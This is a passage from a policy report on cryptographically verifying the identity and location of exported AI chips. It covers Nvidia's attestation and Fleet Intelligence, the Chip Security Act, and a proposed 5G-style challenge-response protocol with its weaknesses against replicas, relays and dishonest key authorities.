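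SLH-DSA doesn't need the record. It chooses from so many possible keys that repeats are rare, and the part that signs the message can tolerate a few. This makes the signature larger, at 7,856 bytes in the most compact version. Signing also takes about a third of a second on the processor in Mattsson and colleagues' comparison, and would probably take longer on an AI chip's small security processor. A delay-based location check has to work in milliseconds, so it would need a faster calculation.

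### Which assumption to trust

Hash-based signatures weaken the quantum argument for SIM-style authentication. One such scheme, SLH-DSA, would remain secure even if someone found a fast way to solve lattice problems, so a key authority that expects this discovery need not choose symmetric keys. SLH-DSA's security rests on much the same kind of assumption as 5G's key derivation, which uses the hash function SHA-256. With SLH-DSA, anyone can check the chip's answer, and no authority needs a copy of the chip's key. The remaining advantages of symmetric keys are speed and short messages, which matter less to an inspector than to a mobile network.

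Government advice reflects greater confidence in hash functions than in lattices. The European Union recommends combining lattice-based methods with older ones where feasible, while the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia either prefer the new methods alone or do not recommend combining the two. No government requires combining SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature method, with an older one. 3GPP explains that cryptographers understand hash functions better and have tried to break them for far longer.

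3GPP also plans to consider at least two algorithms of different types for each purpose, so that a breakthrough against one would not defeat the other. Inspectors could do the same by using an ML-DSA key for routine tests and keeping an SLH-DSA key in reserve. A second key would not help if the chip leaked both through its timing or power use. Such leaks would threaten a symmetric key as well, and Mattsson and colleagues note that attackers increasingly use AI to exploit them.

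### Getting the new signatures into chips

Chip makers have to plan for these algorithms early. Mattsson and colleagues point out that attestation and secure boot, in which a chip checks its firmware before running it, rely on hardware usually installed during manufacturing. They consider devices whose built-in keys cannot change after sale particularly critical.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for the security block in server and AI chips. Its first version could already check LMS signatures on firmware, and version 2.0 added ML-DSA. Hash-based methods such as LMS suit firmware well because the manufacturer signs each release only once and can do so slowly. Attestation is harder for the chip, which has to create signatures itself and keep the private key safe while doing so.

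A chip without the new algorithms in hardware might receive them in a firmware update. But if the chip verifies updates with an older signature algorithm, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an update. Chips that owners expect to use into the 2030s therefore need a post-quantum check on firmware from the start.

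## 2024 to 2026: who holds the keys that identify AI chips

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already builds a signing key into its main data-centre products. The keys came into use with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, as part of *confidential computing*, which lets a customer run a program on a rented machine without the machine's owner seeing the data. Before sending anything confidential, the customer wants proof that the machine contains a genuine Nvidia chip running unaltered firmware, and an inspector could use the same proof.

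### How an Nvidia chip proves its identity

At the factory, each chip gets its own private key, stored in microscopic fuses. Nvidia then signs a *certificate*, a statement that the matching public key belongs to that chip. Nvidia uses its most valuable key, the *root*, only to sign certificates for a few intermediate keys. Those keys sign the chips' certificates, so the root key can stay locked away. Anyone who has the root's public key can check the chain of signatures from the root to a particular chip.

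A check goes roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip gathers its *measurements*, which are hashes of the firmware and settings it recorded when it started up.
3. The chip signs the random number and the measurements together, and returns them with its certificates.
4. The verifier follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root and checks the chip's signature.
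5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for approved firmware, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates.

To stop altered firmware from reporting false measurements, the code that takes the first measurement is a permanent part of the chip. It hashes the first piece of firmware, records the result and only then lets that firmware run. That piece measures the next one, and so on. Any alteration therefore changes a recorded hash before the altered firmware can interfere.

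Customers who do not want to do steps 4 and 5 themselves can send the chip's answer to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which makes the comparisons and returns a signed result. Nvidia also publishes a program that makes the same checks on the customer's own computer.

Hopper chips sign with a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, which a large quantum computer could break.

### What an inspector can check without Nvidia

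A Brazilian inspector could verify the chips in a data centre using a laptop, a copy of Nvidia's root certificate and the owner's list of chips. The laptop can generate the random numbers and check the signatures and certificates without contacting Nvidia, so Nvidia need not know about the inspection.

Some of the other information has to come from Nvidia. The reference values are the easiest to get, because Nvidia signs them and the inspector can download them before the trip. They remain useful until the owner installs newer firmware. Revocation information goes out of date faster. If someone has extracted a chip's private key and Nvidia revoked the certificate after the inspector last checked, a replica with that key would still pass. The certificate also does not name the chip's buyer, so the inspector needs the sales records of Nvidia and its distributors to find out who bought it.

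An inspector can rely less on Nvidia by recording each chip's public key in a register on the first visit. On later visits, the inspector only has to confirm that the chip still uses the same key. Even a thief with Nvidia's root key could not then pass off a replica as a registered chip, because the replica would have a different key.

The table compares Nvidia's position with that of a mobile operator.

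| | Home operator | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets it has to protect | A copy of every SIM key | The keys that sign its certificates |
| What a checker needs for each test | A new vector from the operator | A random number, which the checker can generate |
| What a thief could do with its secrets | Imitate any card the operator has issued | Certify replicas as genuine chips |
| What it can withhold | Vectors, which would stop all new checks | Revocation news, reference values for new firmware, and location results |

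Nvidia can issue certificates without keeping copies of the chips' private keys, although outsiders have to trust that it kept none. It is therefore much less involved in a simple identity check than a home operator, which has to supply data for every check. A SIM-style scheme would give the key holder more work and more power to refuse checks.

### Nvidia's location software

A signature does not show where a chip is. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that estimates a chip's location by timing communication between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia offered it first for Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper.

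The product is now called Fleet Intelligence. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes it as a tool customers use to monitor their chips' performance across several sites. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

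An optional tool does little to stop a customer who plans to resell the chips in China, because that customer can decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the U.S. Department of Commerce that enforces export controls.

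This is like a home operator testing a phone abroad itself and then telling the visited network the result. If Nvidia passed on the chips' signed answers, the bureau could verify the chips' identities itself. It would still have to rely on Nvidia for their location, because Nvidia's servers measure the delays and a chip's signature cannot prove when the answer arrived.

The bureau could avoid this by running delay-based location checks from its own servers and using Nvidia's certificates to confirm which chip replied. A foreign regulator could do the same if the data centre's owner agreed to connect the chips.

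Neither arrangement makes a smuggled chip report its new location, because the smuggler can leave it disconnected from the server. If a company had bought 10,000 chips and 9,400 were reporting, an auditor would know only that 600 were not. Those 600 might be in China, broken, switched off or still in their boxes, and someone would have to visit the site to find out.

In his statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Fleet Intelligence was already deployed but that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). At the hearing, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

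### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, and in June Representative Bill Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the Department of Commerce to ensure that every covered chip sent abroad has a "chip security mechanism", which would show whether anyone had illegally diverted it to a country of concern.

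The term is broader than it sounds, because the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations by an American-based company, one of its subsidiaries or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed signals, or "pings", between the chip and a trusted server at a known location;
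- any other method, or combination of methods, that gives Commerce significant confidence.

In the bill's second option, an attestation is a company's declaration that it can account for all its chips, not the cryptographic attestation described above. American companies would have to certify that they had kept secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal, but the chips would not have to sign anything.

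The amendment does not specify who should run the trusted server in the third option. It could be Nvidia, Commerce or someone else, and the choice would determine whether the government received evidence or only a company's conclusions.

The amendment also permits, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Commerce could require companies to supply the information for this record, which would be the official counterpart of the inspector's register.

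### What changed between the drafts

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, critically compares the committee's text with the original. The committee's version gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days to start requiring security mechanisms, and two years instead of one to study stronger ones. Commerce could then take another two years to require the stronger mechanisms, but would no longer have to require them. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. An owner could, for example, set up replica servers like those in the Super Micro indictment.

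Huizenga's June amendment keeps the one-year deadline but loosens the wording in two places. It replaces the committee's call for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" with a requirement to follow the recommendations that Commerce itself would make to Congress. The committee's text also says the final rule must require reports to Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, while the amendment makes that requirement optional. Without such reports, only Nvidia and its customer might know about the 600 silent chips in the example.

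If the amendment became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until about July 2027 to report to Congress, September to propose a rule, and December to issue the final rule. Any stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030.

The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any location check that needs physical changes to a chip. An extra circuit with a symmetric key for location checks would be such a change, so the law would give Nvidia little reason to add one. But existing signing keys would already support the timed signals.

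### Is chip tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, however, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do what the bill required. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the story.

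Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's conduct supports it. Less than three weeks later, the company made location checks a condition for some customers. However, "feasible" can describe tools that differ greatly in difficulty. A tool that usually identifies the right country when the chip's owner cooperates is much easier to build than one that works against an owner who has engineers and a reason to cheat.

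Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect. That would resemble Petrie's licensing proposal more than SIM authentication abroad. The licence issuer could shut chips down, whereas an inspector only reports the chips' responses.

### The defence bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act's best route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to that bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important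 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

The three chip measures still needed the approval of Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Scott first signalled support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders were expected to release the final text within days.

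The version of the Chip Security Act under negotiation would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final law keeps that choice, it will not specify who checks the chips or whether the checking involves cryptography.

### Who would do the checking

People have proposed checking AI chips for several purposes, and the right verifier depends on the purpose. The American bills concern checks by the exporting country's government. A regulator in the country where a data centre stands might want to check the chips under its own laws. Researchers have also considered an inspectorate that would enforce an AI treaty between states.

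| Verifier | What it wants to find out | What it needs to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting government | Whether a chip has reached a banned country or customer | The chip's identity, country and owner, and who uses it remotely |
| Host-country regulator | Who is running AI hardware on its territory | The number and type of chips, their buildings and their operators |
| Treaty inspectorate | Whether a state is keeping an agreement | The identity and site of every declared chip, what the chips have been running, and whether the state has others |

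A rough location is enough for an exporting government. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, told the hearing that a tag should show which country each exported chip goes to. If a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, Commerce mainly needs to know that it is not in China, though knowing the building would also help. Avellar and Grunewald's on-site procedure would provide that more exact location, using attestation to expose replicas.

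The exporting government also has the easiest relationship with the key holder, because Nvidia is an American company and Congress can require it to hand over records or run checks. Legislators still do not want to depend on the company's good will. Scott opened the hearing by asking whether companies like Nvidia could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

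A chip can be in an approved location and still serve a prohibited customer, which is a harder problem for exporters. Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Department of Commerce announced a rule on remote access on 16 November, and another of the three measures in the defence bill addresses it. A chip's signature and response time don't identify who is renting it, so the government would have to get that information from the cloud company's customer records.

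A host-country regulator can use its own legal powers to enter a building and count the chips, so it has less need for location software. But it may have no power over Nvidia, and would have to ask the company for sales records and notice of revoked certificates. The June amendment gives such regulators no defined role, but it directs Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries whose laws restrict the export of data.

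A treaty inspectorate needs the most information. Baker, Kulp and colleagues have in mind rules such as assessing a powerful model's risks before deploying it widely. To check compliance, inspectors would need to know something about what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers chips that could report how much computing a training run used and how the owner had connected the chips. Inspectors would also have to avoid learning trade secrets or the models' contents, or states would not let them in.

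Even a perfect identity test would cover only the chips that a state chose to declare. Inspectors would need other ways to look for secret data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore treat security features inside chips as one of six largely independent approaches to verification. Two others use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the other three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Most of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

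Export-control records could give a treaty inspectorate a starting point, which is partly why Rehman argues for making Commerce's record of exported chips compulsory. But the June amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States, so the record would leave out the American chips covered by any agreement with China. Nvidia's certificates would not help with Chinese-made chips. A treaty inspectorate would therefore have to deal with several key holders, much as a visited network deals with many home operators. Some of those key holders would be companies in the countries under inspection.

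## A vector protocol for inspecting AI chips, step by step

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggested in a footnote that a scheme for checking chips could borrow from the authentication protocols of 4G and 5G. The paper focused on measuring distance and left the cryptography to later work, including where the chips would store their keys and how the two sides would use them.

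The protocol below is this report's own adaptation of 5G AKA to fill that gap. Nobody has built it or analysed it with a program such as Tamarin, so it could contain flaws like those researchers found in the drafts of 5G.

### From request to confirmation

The chipmaker puts a 256-bit key K in each chip and gives the key authority a copy, filed under the chip's serial number. The chip and the authority each keep a counter, as a SIM card and its home operator do. For now, we assume the authority is honest.

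The authority is in Geneva. An inspector from the Brazilian regulator, whose name in the system is BR-4, wants to check chip 5512 in a data centre in São Paulo.

1. The inspector asks the authority for a vector, sending the chip's serial number, the name BR-4 and a new random request number. The authority checks that the connection really belongs to BR-4 and that BR-4 may test this chip. So far the inspector knows only what the owner has declared.
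2. The authority picks a random challenge, RAND, and takes the next sequence number. It uses K to calculate the token AUTN and the expected response XRES\*, and includes the name BR-4 in both calculations. It keeps XRES\* and sends RAND, AUTN and a hash called HXRES\*, together with the serial number and the request number. The inspector now has a question for chip 5512 and a way to recognise the right answer, but no evidence about the chip.
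3. The inspector sends RAND, AUTN and the name BR-4 to the server that contains the chip. Most AI chips cannot run such an exchange over a network themselves, so the server's ordinary processor passes the message on. The owner controls that processor and could invent an error message, so an error would tell the inspector very little.
4. A protected circuit in the chip checks the MAC and the sequence number in AUTN. If both are in order, it calculates its response, RES\*, which the server sends back. The inspector now has an unchecked answer and, with a clock running since step 3, a response time.
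5. The inspector hashes RAND with RES\* and compares the result with HXRES\*. If they match, the inspector knows that a device with chip 5512's key has answered this challenge, although that device may be somewhere else.
6. The inspector sends RES\* to the authority with RAND and the serial number.
7. The authority compares RES\* with XRES\* and records the result. It now has its own proof that the chip answered.
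8. The authority replies with the result, the serial number, RAND and the name BR-4, and adds a session key if the inspector needs one. The inspector now knows which chip the authority's record refers to.

The two values that matter most are

XRES\* = HMAC-SHA-256(K, "answer" ‖ inspector's name ‖ RAND), cut to 128 bits

HXRES\* = SHA-256(RAND ‖ XRES\*), cut to 128 bits

The other calculations with K also use HMAC-SHA-256, with a different label in place of "answer", so the chip does not need five separate functions.

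Inspectors should forward both right and wrong answers to the authority, and report chips that never reply. 3GPP's *6.1 Primary authentication and key agreement* requires the same of visited networks. If an inspector did not report a failed test, the authority would notice a vector with no result.

### Why the inspector gets only a hash

Suppose the authority sent XRES\* itself in step 2, and the data centre's owner had sold chip 5512 and put a replica in its place. A corrupt inspector could tell the owner the number, the replica would return it, and the authority would record a pass. The inspector could even skip the visit and send the number straight back to Geneva. Even if the inspector were honest, a thief could hack the inspector's laptop and sell the number to the owner.

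With only the hash, none of them can produce the answer. Working back from HXRES\* to XRES\* would take about 2^128 guesses, or 2^64 steps on a quantum computer, which is as impractical as searching for a 128-bit SIM key. Basin and colleagues explain that 5G uses a hash for the same reason.

The hash is less useful if the owner still has chip 5512 running abroad, because the real chip can answer a leaked challenge before the inspection. The authority would then receive an answer that really came from the chip, but would be mistaken about where the chip was.

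### Two chips tested at once

An inspector with thousands of chips to check would test many at once. Suppose chip 5512 is genuine and chip 5513 is a replica. If the authority replied only "correct" or "incorrect", a program that filed the replies in order of arrival could credit 5512's pass to 5513. Mix-ups like this enabled the attack that Tsay and Mjølsnes reported in 2012, and a similar one in a draft of 5G.

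The vectors could also get swapped in step 2. The inspector would then send 5512's challenge to the place in the rack marked 5513, the owner's server would pass it to the real 5512, and the hash would match. The local check cannot reveal this error, because it only shows that the answer fits the vector. But the authority can look up RAND in its records and see that the answer came from 5512. The final confirmation therefore has to name the chip. It also has to include RAND, which distinguishes two tests of the same chip.

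### Checking the chip's firmware

An inspector may also want to know what firmware the chip is running. Nvidia's chips sign a firmware report that anyone can check. In the vector protocol, the chip and the authority would each derive a session key from K, RAND and the name BR-4, and the authority would send its copy to the inspector in step 8. The chip would then send its firmware measurements with a MAC made with the session key. The inspector would calculate the MAC independently and, if the two matched, would know the report was genuine without having to show it to the authority.

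However, an inspector who can check a MAC can also make one, because both use the same calculation. Suppose the chip reports firmware version 9.1, which the regulator has banned. The inspector could change this to 9.2, calculate a new MAC and pass the report to a superior, who could not tell the altered report from a real one even with the session key. The chip's owner could do the same after bribing the inspector for the key.

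A second MAC would make such forgeries detectable. The chip would calculate it from a hash of the report, using a key that only the chip and the authority can derive. The inspector would send the hash and the second MAC to the authority in Geneva, which could confirm, without learning the report's contents, that the chip had produced it. Other governments would still have to trust the authority's confirmation.

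If the inspector only needs to know whether the firmware is on an approved list, the protocol does not need a session key. The chip would include its measurements in the calculation of RES\*. The authority would calculate the expected response for each approved version and put its hash in the vector, and the inspector would see which hash matched. Each extra version adds 16 bytes to the vector. However, a vector made before the authority approved a new version would not contain that version's hash, so the inspector could not use it to confirm that the version is approved.

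### Storing a year of vectors

A 5G vector has four parts, according to 3GPP's *3 Definitions and abbreviations*. The hash is 16 bytes long because 3GPP's *A.5 HRES\* and HXRES\* derivation function* keeps only 128 of its 256 bits.

| Part of the vector | Bytes |
|---|---|
| RAND | 16 |
| AUTN | 16 |
| HXRES\* | 16 |
| Session key | 32 |
| Total | 80 |

Checking 100,000 chips once a day for a year takes 36.5 million vectors, or about 2.9 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Storing an eight-byte serial number with each vector would raise this to 3.2 gigabytes. An ordinary server could calculate the whole set in minutes.

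Carrying a stock like this departs from 5G, which does not let visited networks collect vectors in advance. So does storing the session keys, since a 5G home operator releases the key only after checking the answer. A thief who copied the full vectors could use the keys to forge firmware reports until the stock ran out. Inspectors who don't need to check reports offline should therefore carry vectors without session keys. Each of these vectors takes up 48 bytes, and a year's stock takes up 1.75 gigabytes.

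### Timing the reply

If the authority ran a delay-based location check from Geneva, about 9,300 kilometres from São Paulo, the signal would need at least 93 milliseconds for the round trip through optical fibre. A chip in Beijing, which is closer to Geneva, could respond sooner.

A server in São Paulo that already has a vector can do much better. It starts its clock when it sends RAND and stops it when RES\* arrives. It can then check the hash on the spot and forward RES\* to Geneva hours later, because the timed part of the exchange doesn't involve the authority.

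Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Radio and laser links can be faster, up to the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond. An inspector who wants a limit that holds for any equipment should use the vacuum speed, which gives 750 kilometres. A circle of either radius around São Paulo covers only Brazil and the Atlantic.

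The choice of speed matters more near a restricted country. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo timed from Osaka, with an average one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out Shanghai. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is about 1,400 kilometres, which includes Shanghai, about 1,360 kilometres away. The inspector would then need a server closer to Tokyo to rule Shanghai out.

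IAPS expects delay-based checks to fail often, perhaps more than half the time, for chips that are where they should be, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. In its data, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai averaged 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The owner can also delay a reply deliberately, but *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) points out that this makes the range of possible locations suspiciously wide. Since ordinary network delays can do the same, a slow reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

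#### Estimates and hard limits

Published accuracy figures are usually better than these limits. A later outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research with a median error under 100 kilometres. In that approach, servers at known locations first measure signal delays between one another to establish how delay relates to distance on real networks. Several of them then measure the chip's response time, typically 20 times each, and combine their shortest results. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles.

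These figures are estimates that assume normal network speeds. The reply would have to arrive in about 0.5 milliseconds to guarantee that a chip is within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of a server. An owner with a private connection faster than the ordinary internet can make a chip seem closer than it is, so the estimates may fail against a smuggler even if they work well for honest owners. The hard limit is less precise but does not have this weakness.

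Repeating the measurement uses up vectors. Twenty rounds a day for 100,000 chips would take 730 million vectors a year, or 35 gigabytes without session keys. A server with a session key could instead generate its own challenges after the first round, but anyone who obtained that key could answer them.

The chip's calculation should take only a few microseconds in a dedicated circuit, which adds less than a kilometre to the limit. Passing the message through the server's software probably takes longer. The inspector should not subtract that delay from the measured time, because a cheating owner could build a faster path and use the time saved to keep the chip further away.

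The authority can confirm that the chip answered a particular server, but not how long the answer took, so a hacked server could report false times. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers moved a device's apparent location by about 700 kilometres. Using servers run by several organisations, each with its own name and vectors, would make such attacks harder.

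#### Cost and coverage

IAPS estimates that several dozen servers could check worldwide that chips are outside restricted countries, and that the system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared delay-based checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. But the researchers found serious limits to delay-based checks and recommended inspections as a supplement.

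IAPS notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that delay-based checks show little while chips are being shipped or stored. It suggests using these checks for routine monitoring and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

### Reused vectors

The sequence number lets the real chip reject a reused challenge, but a replica loaded with the recorded answer can skip that check and replay the answer to the inspector. The inspector's program therefore has to delete each vector after use, and the authority should refuse to confirm the same vector twice.

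A 3G network may resend a challenge when a phone does not respond, but even this kind of retry is dangerous when inspecting AI chips. If the server in São Paulo did this, the owner could ignore the first attempt, forward the challenge to the real chip on another continent and store the answer. When the server resent the challenge, the replica would reply with the stored answer within a millisecond. The server should therefore count a timeout as a failed attempt and use a new vector for the next one.

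A thief who copies an inspector's stock of vectors can cause similar trouble. If the owner gets the challenges before the inspector uses them, the real chip can answer them all in advance, and a replica loaded with the answers will pass both the hash check and the delay-based location check. The inspector can guard against this by mixing in some vectors fetched from the authority during the visit, which the thief could not have copied beforehand. Adding a new random number to the challenge would not work, because the authority has to know the whole challenge when it calculates the hash.

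### Relayed answers

If the owner has a replica forward each challenge to the real chip, all the cryptographic checks succeed, and an inspector can detect the relay only by the delay it adds.

After disconnecting the rack, an on-site inspector can also time the chip's reply over a short cable, in case the owner has hidden an outside connection. A reply within 0.1 milliseconds puts the chip within 15 kilometres. A remote server can't detect a relay to a chip inside the radius its time limit allows. If that radius is 750 kilometres, a chip declared in São Paulo could be in Rio de Janeiro. That might not matter to an exporting government, but it would to a treaty inspectorate trying to count the chips in each building.

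Relaying is more attractive near borders. IAPS considers a chip that is declared to be in Gdansk, Poland, but is really in Kaliningrad, a Russian city about 100 kilometres away. It estimates that renting a private optical fibre between the two cities would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which someone with a building full of AI chips could afford. A server in Gdansk would need a reply within about 0.7 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad.

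### A copied key

Instead of relaying answers, the owner could extract K from the chip, load it into a replica and send the real chip abroad. The replica could then answer every challenge at the right speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats protecting the chip's key as the main security problem in remote location checks. Tee and Happel name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that might extract such a key.

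The sequence number does not expose the copy. Suppose the real chip leaves São Paulo with its counter at 41. The authority issues challenge 42, and the replica accepts it and sets its own counter to 42. The same happens with 43. The real chip's counter stays at 41, but nobody notices because nobody is testing that chip. Even if the authority tested both devices, sending 44 to the replica and 45 to the real chip, each would receive a number higher than its last and answer correctly.

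Changing the key after every test would help a little. If the chip and the authority each replaced K with a new key derived from K and RAND, a copy that missed a test would stop working. But the owner could forward every challenge to the other device so that both always had the current key. Inspectors would also have to use their vectors in the right order, which would be awkward if several inspectors tested the same chip.

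The authority could spot a copy if chips with the same serial number answered in São Paulo and Frankfurt within a few milliseconds. A smuggler can avoid detection by keeping the real chip away from any server that might test it. Fingerprints like Tee and Happel's could be more useful, because a replica with the right key would still have the wrong manufacturing irregularities. Their method is too slow for a delay-based location check but fast enough for an inspector on site.

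Signing keys have the same weakness, since a replica with a stolen private key can sign anything. In both cases each chip has its own key, so a laboratory that extracted one key a day would need 27 years to copy the keys of 10,000 chips. Large-scale smugglers would probably look for an easier method, such as bribing an inspector or breaking into the authority's database.

### When the key authority is offline

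If the connection to Geneva fails, an inspector with a stock of vectors can continue with steps 3 to 5. The hash check and the delay-based location check still work. The inspector stores each RES\* and sends it to the authority once the connection returns. Until then the results are provisional, because nobody has confirmed the serial numbers.

An inspector without stored session keys cannot check firmware reports, so that check has to wait. If a chip's counter is ahead of the authority's, the chip will reject the inspector's vectors. Its inspection then has to wait for new vectors from the authority, which alone can read the resynchronisation token and issue them.

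A year's supply of vectors would keep inspections going through a long outage, but anyone who stole it could feed a year's challenges to the chips in advance. A month's supply would probably cover most outages, and for 100,000 chips tested once a day, it would take only 144 megabytes without session keys. The authority could also set an expiry date for each vector and refuse to confirm answers that arrive later. After a theft, it could cancel the stolen vectors and give the inspector a new set.

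If the authority shut down for good, inspectors could test chips only until they used up their remaining vectors. With public-key signatures, they could keep testing for as long as they trusted the existing certificates.

### What the chip would need

IAPS thinks the security modules in existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably handle challenge and response after a firmware update, but the vector protocol needs somewhat more than that.

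| Part | Purpose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for a 256-bit key | Keeps K where only the protected circuit can read it | The maker has to install K and send the authority a copy securely |
| HMAC-SHA-256 circuit | Checks AUTN and calculates RES\* and the session key | Its timing and power use must not reveal K |
| Counter memory | Keeps the latest sequence numbers when the power is off | The owner must not be able to reset it |
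| Access to firmware measurements | Lets the circuit include them in a report or in RES\* | Altered firmware must not be able to change them |
| Narrow connection to the server | Carries challenges in and answers out | The server's processor must not be able to copy K or use it for anything else |
| Protection against tampering | Makes K hard to extract | The owner has the chip for years and can take it to a laboratory |

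The chip does not need a clock for this, because the inspector's server does the timing. It does not need a random number generator either, since the authority chooses the challenges and the counter shows that they are new.

The counter could be the most awkward part. Fuses like those that store Nvidia's signing keys cannot be reset, which is good for security, but each can record only one event. Twenty tests a day for five years would use up 36,500 fuses, so the chip would more likely need a small rewritable memory with its own protection. If 50 inspectors each carried a stock of vectors, the chip would need a separate entry for each inspector, so that using one inspector's vectors did not cancel another's. Sixty-four entries of six bytes each would take up 384 bytes.

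Chips already in use have no K. Their makers could send them one over an encrypted connection. But as with eSIM downloads, an attacker who recorded the transfer could later recover K with a quantum computer if the encryption relied on today's public-key methods. The connection would therefore need a post-quantum method such as ML-KEM, and the chip would need a trustworthy way to prove its identity before receiving K.

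## Whether an inspector can trust the holder of the keys

The vector protocol assumes an honest key authority. Suppose instead that the authority answers to the government whose data centre the inspector is checking. That government has declared 10,000 chips at the site, but it has moved 2,000 of them to a secret location and replaced them with replicas.

The authority has a copy of every K, so it can load the missing chips' keys into the replicas. The replicas will then pass every cryptographic check, and will respond fast enough to pass a delay-based location check too. The authority could also invent serial numbers and keys for chips that no factory made. The hash, the sequence number and the inspector's name in each vector protect against dishonest owners and inspectors, but not against the authority, because it calculates the correct answers.

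### What else a dishonest authority can do

The authority can make a genuine chip fail by putting a wrong hash in the vector. The chip answers correctly, but its answer doesn't match the hash, so the inspector sees the same mismatch that a replica's guess would have produced. A government might do this to a foreign company's data centre, or to discredit an inspector who reports too many failures.

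The authority that holds the keys can also refuse to issue authentication vectors. Refusing every request would be obvious, but if it withheld vectors for only a few hundred chips and blamed a database fault, the refusal would look like an ordinary delay. Because each request names a chip, the authority also learns in advance which chips the inspector wants to check and can warn their owner.

An inspector can reduce both problems by requesting vectors for all 10,000 chips well before the visit and waiting until arrival to choose which chips to test. Without session keys, the vectors take up only 480 kilobytes. The authority then doesn't learn which chips the inspector chose until the answers come back, when it is too late to prepare those chips.

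Even a satisfied inspector has trouble convincing anyone else. If the authority signs each vector, the inspector can show another government the signed hash and an answer that matches it. The inspector could not have calculated that answer, so it came either from a device with K or from the authority. This is useful evidence if the other government trusts the authority not to help the inspector cheat, but it does not show where the device was. The authority's signature also has to be post-quantum, which brings public-key cryptography back into the scheme. A failed test convinces nobody, because an inspector can always send in a random number and claim that the chip returned it.

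### Why roaming partners accept the same powers

A home operator could do all of this to a visited network. The table shows why it would seldom want to.

| What the key holder does | Result in roaming | Result in a chip inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vouches for a device that does not exist | It owes the visited network for everything the false subscriber uses | It hides a missing chip and pays nothing |
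| Disowns a real device | It loses revenue and angers a customer | It gets an honest owner into trouble |
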